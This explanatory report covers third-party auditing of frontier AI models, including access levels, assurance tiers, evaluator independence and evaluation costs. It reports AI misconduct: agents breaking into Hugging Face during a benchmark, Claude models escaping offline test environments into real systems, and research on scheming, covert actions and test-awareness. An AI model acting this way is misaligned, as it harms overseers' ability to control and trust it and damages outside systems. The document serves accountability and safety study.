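# Third-Party Auditing of AI Models: Who Can Do It, What It Costs and What Results Are Checked Against

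## What a third-party audit of an AI model is

A third-party audit of an AI model is a check by outsiders on what a company says about the safety of a model it has trained, or on how the company handles the model's risks. These models are general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks with software tools. Their developers (the companies that train them) test them before release and publish summaries of the results, usually in a document called a system card. The developer has a financial interest in a favourable result, and customers, insurers and regulators can seldom repeat the tests because much of the material is confidential. Investors in listed companies and buyers of packaged food face a similar problem, and in both cases outsiders inspect confidential records and publish conclusions that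 others rely on.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit in two parts: outsiders rigorously check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and they judge whether its systems and conduct meet the standards that apply. For both, the outsiders need "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best of their time. Much outside testing of AI falls short of this definition. Someone who tests the public product through an ordinary account may do valuable research, but has no access to non-public information. A test also falls short if its results aren't compared with a claim or standard, because there is then no basis for a verdict.

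### Scores, attacks and judgements

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a benchmark score as a function of the model, the settings, the harness and the scoring. The harness is the software around the model in a test: its prompts, tools, memory and limits. Two companies can therefore correctly report different scores for the same model on the same questions.

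In red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. In 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers to test GPT-4o. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases from March to June, using an internal tool for the first three and the iPhone app for the last. Red-teaming produces a list of failures. If the list is short, the model may be robust, or the red-teamers may have lacked time or skill. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

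An evaluation is any test or study of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing, so benchmarks and red-teaming both count. An audit uses evaluations as evidence, along with documents, logs and interviews, to judge whether a claim holds or a standard is met. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between an evaluation, which is a particular test, and an "assessment", which is the broader judgement on whether the evidence supports a claim.

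Usage is looser in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety capabilities and mitigations. Under this description, the developer chooses the claims. Brundage and colleagues object that a company can then make only trivial ones. If a company claims only that it thought about safety before release, an outsider can verify the claim, but the public learns almost nothing. The second half of their definition therefore adds an assessment of the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

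The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" describe who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, the developer checks itself. In a second-party assessment, someone with a stake in the product does it, typically a customer deciding whether to buy. A third party has no stake in the result. Some cases don't fit these categories well. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's models, and each was outside the company it assessed but also competed with it. An evaluator (the outside body that runs the tests) also has some stake in the result while it depends on the developer's goodwill for access or money.

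Every evaluation also needs a ground truth, which the evaluator checks results against to decide whether they are correct. It can be an answer key, a program that tests the model's code, or an expert's opinion. If the ground truth is wrong, a right answer counts as a failure. OpenAI lists this among the standard hazards of testing.

How much an evaluator can find out depends on their access to the model, which the field divides into three kinds. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the raw reasoning it writes before its answer (its "chain of thought") or the probabilities it gives to possible words. White-box access covers all of the model's internals: the architecture, the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the values that pass through the network as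 it runs). Brundage and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for material that these three kinds leave out, namely training data, source code, logs and minutes of meetings. They report that most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that evaluators often also get little information and time, and that the field has no common framework for describing what they get.

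### From "safe to release" to a claim that someone can check

Before an audit can begin, someone has to specify which model is being audited, what it is claimed to be safe against, how safe, in whose hands and until when. Without these details, no test result could contradict the claim that "the model is safe to release".

OpenAI's playbook sorts testable claims into claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. Each kind needs its own test, so it helps to settle first which kind a claim is. To test a capability claim, the evaluator gives the model good tools and a generous budget and tries to bring out its best performance, which is called elicitation. To test a claim about safeguards, the evaluator makes the strongest credible attack on the product with its protections switched on. To test a comparison, the evaluator keeps the tasks,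 scoring and budget the same across models. Capability and safeguards need separate tests because a model may look harmless either because it can't do something or because a filter stops it, and a model that relies on a filter is no longer harmless when someone gets round it.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is safe to release because it is not capable enough to help criminals break into company networks. This is a capability claim, so the evaluator should test the model with its safeguards off.

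Audits also differ in which version of the model they test. In 2023, an early outside test of GPT-4 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did not cover the version that went on sale. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces the caveat that a reliable judgement would require experiments on "the final version of the deployed model". The practice has since become stricter. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the final checkpoint (a saved state of the model), a "railfree" version of it, and access to the raw chain of thought.

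The developer in this case also has to define the harm, because "cyberattack" covers everything from a phishing email to the sabotage of a power station. It might settle on a single outcome, in which the model, working alone, completes a multi-step intrusion into a simulated company network.

The conditions of a test matter as much as the harm it tests for. OpenAI cites an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, on simulated networks of this sort. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent, and it was still rising at the largest budget tested. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore applies only to the budget tested. Results also depend on how much reasoning the model is set to do. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI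 measured safety behaviour, such as the handling of disallowed content, at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there. It measured capabilities at the highest settings to get an upper bound. Both choices make sense, but a reader would be wrong to treat the safety results as a worst case.

With a threshold and a date, the claim might read:

> With its safeguards off, version 2.1 of the model completes fewer than 5 per cent of intrusion exercises of the stated type, working alone in the stated harness with 100 million tokens per attempt. This result applies to the version on sale on 1 November 2026.

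An evaluator can calculate how much testing the claim needs if the exercises are independent draws from the stated type. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail *n* exercises in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent when *n* is 59. The evaluator therefore needs 59 straight failures to support the claim with the usual 95 per cent confidence, or 93 exercises in total if the model succeeds once. A run of 20 straight failures is compatible with a true success rate of almost 14 per cent.

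The threshold is open to dispute. At a success rate of 5 per cent, an attacker who can pay for twenty attempts will succeed once on average. OpenAI therefore recommends considering the expected cost of a successful attempt as well as the success rate in reports, and a threshold in money might suit this claim better. The claim includes a date because developers change models, filters and tools without changing the product name.

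Even when the claim holds up to all this, it does not establish that the model is "safe to release". It covers only one harm, and applying results from simulated networks to real ones requires judgement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, who finds it "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings.

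Larger safety claims have to break into several smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, is assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims it will examine:

- training did not reward subversion;
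- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Through an ordinary interface, an outsider could begin to test only the claim about evaluations and red-teaming. Testing the others requires training records, logs of the company's own use, and raw reasoning.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

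One audit can deserve much more confidence than another that reaches the same favourable conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate this confidence. At higher levels, the evaluator relies less on the developer's word.

| Level | Time and access | What the evaluator takes on trust | What it could conclude | Feasible (authors' estimate, January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
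| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions, some internal information | The developer's statements, largely at face value | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical, and that the developer is not actively deceiving it | The developer's own capability results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
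| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full access, including hardware and unannounced inspections | That no wholly unknown method of evasion exists, and no unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | The developer keeps to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

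The main divide on the scale is between audits that can catch only error and those that can also catch deception. An AAL-1 audit can catch dangerous capabilities that show up under standard methods, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will miss capabilities that take skill to elicit, and it cannot guard against a developer that hides things. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit. They still recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI because evaluators can do it now, early pilots exist, and it yields meaningful evidence beyond the developer's self-assessment.

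At AAL-2, the evaluator draws its conclusions mainly from evidence it has gathered itself. It reruns a sample of the developer's internal tests to see whether they went as described, compares a statistical signature of the model it examined with that of the model on sale, and asks staff how decisions are really made to check their answers against the written policy. This is enough to expose sloppiness and selective reporting of good results, but it could still miss a secret training run. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for only the most advanced developers, for example those that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. Deeper audits take more of everyone's time and expose more secrets, so the paper reserves them for cases where a wrong conclusion would do the most harm. Beyond these two recommendations, it leaves open which level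 a given system needs.

The upper levels face what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. An evaluator must know that it has seen everything before it can say that a company has no hidden model. One approach is compute accounting, which tracks the use of a company's processors closely enough that a secret training run would leave some processor time unaccounted for. Brundage and colleagues describe this as technically challenging to do well. AAL-4 would also require chips that give cryptographically signed evidence of their own state and several audit teams with no shared dependencies, among other things. It is based on arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for both assume large investments that begin soon.

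The scale is a proposal. Its estimates of what each level detects are based on reasoning and on experience in other industries because, the authors say, auditing in their full sense does not yet exist. Many of them work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, and would gain from a rule that required audits. This is a reason to treat their recommendations with care, but less of a reason to doubt their descriptions of the lower levels, where they openly say how little such audits establish.

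### The model or the company

Most outside testing so far has examined models. Brundage and colleagues argue that it is better to audit the company as a whole, because an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the danger. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one.

An evaluator may examine a company's flagship product but miss a riskier research model used internally, which may have wider permissions than any product the company sells ("portfolio blindness"). The tested configuration may differ from the one customers use because someone has since added a tool, relaxed a filter or changed which requests go to which model ("configuration drift"). A model that is safe on its own may be unsafe in a larger system. For example, it may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but carry it out inside an agent, a program that chains many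 small steps together. A company may also protect its public service but secure its stored weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. To avoid these errors, an evaluator would have to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who decides what and whether practice matches policy.

Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several systems acting together, adds sources of variation to the result at each step. "It's a mess," she said. A score on a fixed set of tasks is narrow, but another evaluator can reproduce it. Nobody has an equivalent for a company's safety culture, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of safety culture. They call for research into how to combine such different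 kinds of evidence. They would keep model tests, but they want evaluators to state what has to be true of the rest of the company for a model's result to apply to all of it.

Events in summer 2026 support the wider view. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a cybersecurity benchmark. Claude models escaped test environments that were supposed to have no internet connection and entered other organisations' real systems. In both cases, the danger came from how the developers used their own models and set up their tests, which an evaluator testing only the public product would not have seen.

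### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

The first outside tests of frontier models were small and informal. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, recorded these tests and reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since. METR described the work as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments from the companies. Government institutes in Britain and the United States then began to test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers fixed before launch. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named both institutes and three private evaluators as partners, and said that outside assessors had tested early checkpoints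 of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Unlike earlier checks, this review tested a company's argument. METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, as well as its own impressions of the models. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In October and November, METR posted reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on its site.

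After the summer's incidents, developers began letting evaluators work inside their companies, with access to systems and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such "embedded" evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff. This goes well beyond the access typical of assurance level AAL-1, but Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture, which AAL-3's white-box access would include. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and the questions they would examine, but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level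 access Altman had promised.

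## Who can evaluate frontier models independently

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world independently evaluate frontier models. Most are small research groups. Government institutes, commercial firms, benchmark maintainers and university groups also test models, and in 2025 two rival developers tested each other's models. The people with the most skill and the best access often have close ties to the developers, which makes it harder to choose an independent evaluator.

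### Research groups

METR has some of the deepest access of any evaluator. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six METR researchers there as they would with a colleague. The researchers cannot access customer data or privileged communications with lawyers. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces, METR will set its own priorities within that run.

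METR also investigates incidents. Two of its employees and a contractor wrote a report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR told CNBC it took no payment for the work. It worked alongside Redwood Research, and by October it was also investigating the Claude incidents, according to Tom's Guide. A team this small can't cover a whole company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects the six researchers at Anthropic to use most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

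Apollo Research looks for a form of deception called "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI to build tests that count covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Apollo and OpenAI found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. Some of that fall may not reflect a real improvement, because models that recognise a test may behave better during it.

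Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that they may examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with the company, and may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots."

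Transluce builds software for studying the behaviour of AI agents. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will have access to at least one internal-only model, raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts from past training and test runs, but this is not comparable to an employee's access.

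SecureBio tests what models know about biology. According to NPR, it agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the minimum conditions of an evaluation, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* page says Transluce founded and chairs the forum.

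### Governments, firms, universities and rivals

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. It tests models with question sets, with agent tasks in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer, and with experts who probe for weaknesses. It also runs studies that compare people who use an AI model with people who use existing tools such as internet search. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it took its present name in February 2025, the institute judged the science of evaluation too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe.

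The British institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, to develop tests jointly with Scale AI, a private company whose research arm had already co-created the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. A developer could have its model tested once, through Scale, and choose whether to share the results with governments. Scale argued that this would spare the government the cost of building its own testing infrastructure. Under the EU's AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, a power the British institute lacks. State bodies face pressures of their own, since a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome bad news about it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial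 influence.

Commercial firms vary more than any other group. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Vals AI builds benchmarks for tasks in particular industries, and Irregular tests models' hacking skills. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. Firms like these can hire quickly, but those that hope for repeat business have a reason to avoid upsetting their clients.

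Organizations that maintain benchmarks make it possible to compare developers. Epoch AI maintains a set of hard mathematics problems, the ARC Prize Foundation sets puzzles that are easy for people and hard for models, and Artificial Analysis combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. Most of this work requires only an ordinary interface, so these organizations can test a model even if its developer would rather they didn't.

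Anka Reuel, a Stanford evaluation researcher, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also act as evaluators. A university pays its staff regardless of what they find, and much of the criticism of existing tests comes from academics. But academics usually lack non-public evidence. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter asking companies for broader access for independent researchers, alongside embedded evaluators.

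Rival developers have the skill and computing power to test each other's models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI tested how Claude models handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards), questions that invite made-up answers, and opportunities to scheme. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, support for dangerous actions, self-preservation and the ability to evade safety checks. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns. It also reports that Claude models handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

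These findings were useful, and each company had a motive to look hard for faults in its competitor's models, but neither examined the other's unreleased models. The arrangement was also fragile. In the month the two companies published their results, Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a suspected breach of its terms of use.

| Type | Examples | Strongest at | Access so far | What it cannot do |
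|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research groups, mostly nonprofit | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio, Redwood Research | Dangerous capabilities, deception, incident investigations | From four days with a model to months inside a company | Cover a whole company, or insist on access |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, EU AI Office | Risks to national security | Models before release, by agreement in Britain and the US; legal powers in the EU | Certify that a model is safe, in the UK institute's own view |
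| Commercial firms | Faculty (Accenture), Vals AI, Irregular, Goodfire, Scale AI | Safeguards, hacking, industry tasks, model internals | From a public interface to employee-like access | Criticise a client at no risk to future sales |
| Benchmark keepers | Epoch AI, ARC Prize, Artificial Analysis | Comparing models on the same tasks | Mostly public interfaces | Check training, internal use or governance |
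| University groups | Individual researchers and labs | New methods, criticism of existing tests | Mostly public products | See confidential evidence without a special agreement |
| Rival developers | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | Bringing out failures they know from their own models | Each other's released models | Act without a commercial stake |

### Why biology and classified work need specialists

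A good programmer with a background in statistics can run many frontier evaluations. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator also has to know which steps are difficult, who might attempt them and what already stops them. The AI Security Institute calls this work risk modelling, which means mapping the path from a capability to a harm and then designing tests for the points where a model could make a difference. The institute notes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might follow them. Governments hold much of this information and can't give it to evaluators who lack security clearance, but a state body can use it to design its tests.

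Evaluators also can't safely run the most direct test, which would be to ask volunteers to make a pathogen with a model's help, so they have to use a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Success at the harmless task is informative only if it predicts success at the dangerous one, and only a specialist can judge whether it does. Details that look minor to a generalist can change the result. For example, if the concern is that a model will help beginners, the test questions should be ones a beginner would ask, because an expert who phrases them well may get better help than a beginner would.

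Few organisations have both this expertise and the engineering skills to draw out a model's full capabilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia or subcontract parts of an audit. A developer could then have METR examine its models' behaviour, SecureBio test their knowledge of biology, and a government institute assess anything that depends on classified information. The public report on biology would probably be incomplete, because a precise account of where a model helps most would also be useful to an attacker.

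### A test of independence

METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a good general test. It asks staff to imagine publishing every potential conflict in full, and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes this test and turns it against the field. To apply it, a reader needs to know what to look for:

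1. Does the developer own part of the evaluator, or do the evaluator or its staff own shares in the developer?
2. How much of the evaluator's income comes from one developer, including its employees?
3. What other business do the two have with each other?
4. Have staff moved between them, in either direction?
5. Who selected the evaluator?
6. Who approves the individuals who do the work?

Ownership is the simplest of these to check. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, rules out evaluators that frontier companies own or govern. This is a problem for Scale AI, because Meta bought 49 per cent of it in June 2025. An evaluator's dependence on income from the companies it audits is a matter of degree. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to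 dry up?" after an unfavourable report.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can affect its independence even when its income from auditing is small. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) and Accenture announced a joint business group to bring Claude to corporate customers, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Nine months later, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture is a large firm with many clients and could probably survive losing the evaluation contract, but a damaging report on Claude would hurt a product it helps to sell. Accenture therefore appears to fall short of two standards for independence. The signatories of the September letter rule out evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria, as Clubic reports them, include real independence, with no shares in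 the company and no financial or operational dependence on it.

Past collaboration can also compromise an evaluator by leading it to judge its own work. Apollo helped OpenAI develop the anti-scheming training method that reduced covert actions, and it will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developer. If that training includes the method or one derived from it, someone else should check that part.

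Staff movement between developers and auditors creates another kind of conflict of interest. A former employee may still own shares or have friends on the team under review, and may be slow to question practices they helped set up. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people who leave a developer wait before they audit and auditors wait before they join one. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI audits and has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Few people can do this work, and cooling-off periods would leave even fewer available. Barring people only from auditing their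 former employer would exclude fewer of them than barring them from all auditing, and would still address the most direct conflict.

Almost every current arrangement handles the selection and approval of evaluators badly. Developers choose their own evaluators, and a company that can choose freely can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Developers have a legitimate reason to approve individual staff, who will see trade secrets and sensitive security information. But approval also allows a developer to turn away a known critic, so evaluators should at least report any refusals and the reasons given.

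### Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI

Transluce and Goodfire come out of the test very differently.

Transluce holds no equity in AI developers, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse or dependant, from evaluations of that developer's systems. It had carried out no paid evaluations by that update, and it isn't taking payment for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

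Transluce's income is less clearly independent of developers. In 2025, it received 6 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees. The donations were unrestricted and the companies themselves gave nothing, but 38 per cent of Transluce's revenue came from people who worked for two of the developers it might evaluate. A sceptic could suspect Transluce of being too harsh in its work at OpenAI as easily as too kind, because the larger share came from employees of OpenAI's main rival. Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so the figures would exclude any money from former employees or outside investors.

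Transluce's conflict-of-interest policy has no cooling-off period, so someone who left OpenAI last month and sold their shares could in principle evaluate OpenAI today. Staff must report potential conflicts, and Transluce can recuse them or give their work extra scrutiny. OpenAI selected Transluce for the pilot and must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for further access OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. On balance, Transluce does badly on the points that OpenAI controls and well on the rest, and it has published enough for readers to tell which points OpenAI controls.

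Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The main aims are to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment (how far a model acts as its developer intends). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

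That seems right because of Goodfire's other business with OpenAI. If Goodfire helps to fix a training run, it can't then give an independent verdict on the result. Its ownership is a further complication, since Anthropic took part in Goodfire's 2025 funding round and so invested in a company that now works inside its rival. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is accurate, turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its freedom, but it doesn't change the job Goodfire has agreed to do. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a reader who wants an outside check on OpenAI's claims should treat Goodfire as a supplier.

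### Is anyone independent enough?

Bak-Coleman thinks the field as a whole fails METR's test. He traced the money and careers behind the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same names repeatedly. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. He says these charities fund the evaluators, and staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and also worked for a philanthropic organisation and a university research centre that Bak-Coleman places in the same funding network.

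Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same structure in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" funded through a friendly charity. Few people would trust that evaluator. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He considers this beside the point because his complaint is about the structure and whether the public can be expected to trust it.

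Evaluators mainly reply that nobody else could do the job. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluation requires experts, and that this probably means "their careers have crossed" with those of the people they assess. METR acknowledges that free computing power and work with non-public models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It also says that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and that it weighs "required skills and potential bias" under its conflict-of-interest policy. Brundage defends AVERI's donations from people inside the industry on other grounds. He told Fortune, as cited by The Decoder, that the donors "know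 where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

Bloomfield explains why experts have worked in the industry, but not why their organisations should depend on its money. Disclosure helps readers discount a report but doesn't remove the incentive to soften it. Bak-Coleman documents ties but doesn't point to a finding that an evaluator softened because of them. He also doesn't claim that no independent evaluator exists. He exempts a few Forum members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and his argument about private donors doesn't apply to a publicly funded government institute.

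His evidence most weakens the idea that several evaluators are automatically safer than one. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want companies to embed more than one organisation, so that different viewpoints can correct each other. This works only if the organisations don't share a weakness. Two nonprofits with the same donors and overlapping boards could make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement would add little. A developer that wants people to believe its results would do better to pair a research group such as METR with a government institute or a university team that has different funders and no former colleagues in common.

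## What an evaluation costs and who pays for it

Using two evaluators with different funders costs more than using one, but few public figures show how much more. An evaluation has six main costs: staff, computing power to run the model, test tasks, payments to people who attempt the same tasks for comparison, secure facilities and legal work. Benchmark maintainers often publish what they spend on computing. The other costs mostly stay private because, as Brundage and colleagues report, evaluators almost always work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. Any estimate of those costs therefore depends on assumptions, which readers with better figures can replace.

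### Running the model

Ordinary benchmarks are cheap to run. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses later data from the same leaderboard, reports a median cost of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks. Costs vary widely by model. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Longer tasks also cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single run through SWE-bench Multimodal, a software-engineering benchmark, cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models.

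Frontier models are getting more expensive to evaluate even though AI is getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token counts from three benchmarks with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are larger and write much more reasoning before they answer. In the paper's example, computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

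At these rates, an evaluator who must test each new frontier model would pay between $3,000 and $18,000 next year for a test that costs $1,000 this year. That range is too wide for a precise forecast, and it comes from only a few record-setting models on each benchmark. But it suggests that a fixed annual computing budget will buy less testing of frontier models each year.

Safety tests can cost far more than benchmarks. Testing the opening section's claim about network intrusions takes at least 59 attempts of 100 million tokens each, whereas Kapoor and colleagues' attempts averaged about 115,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, one intrusion attempt costs $1,500 and all 59 cost $88,500. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs 93 attempts in total, which cost $139,500. The actual cost could be lower, because agents reread much of the same text and providers charge less for repeated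 input. It could also be higher, because Claude Opus 4.1's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens. At Gemini 2.0 Flash's input price, 59 attempts would cost $590.

The budget also affects what the evaluator finds. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent) in a run that cost roughly $20,000. Epoch then let the same model make more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more. All attempts together cost more than $220,000. The successful solutions to those three problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have stopped them all.

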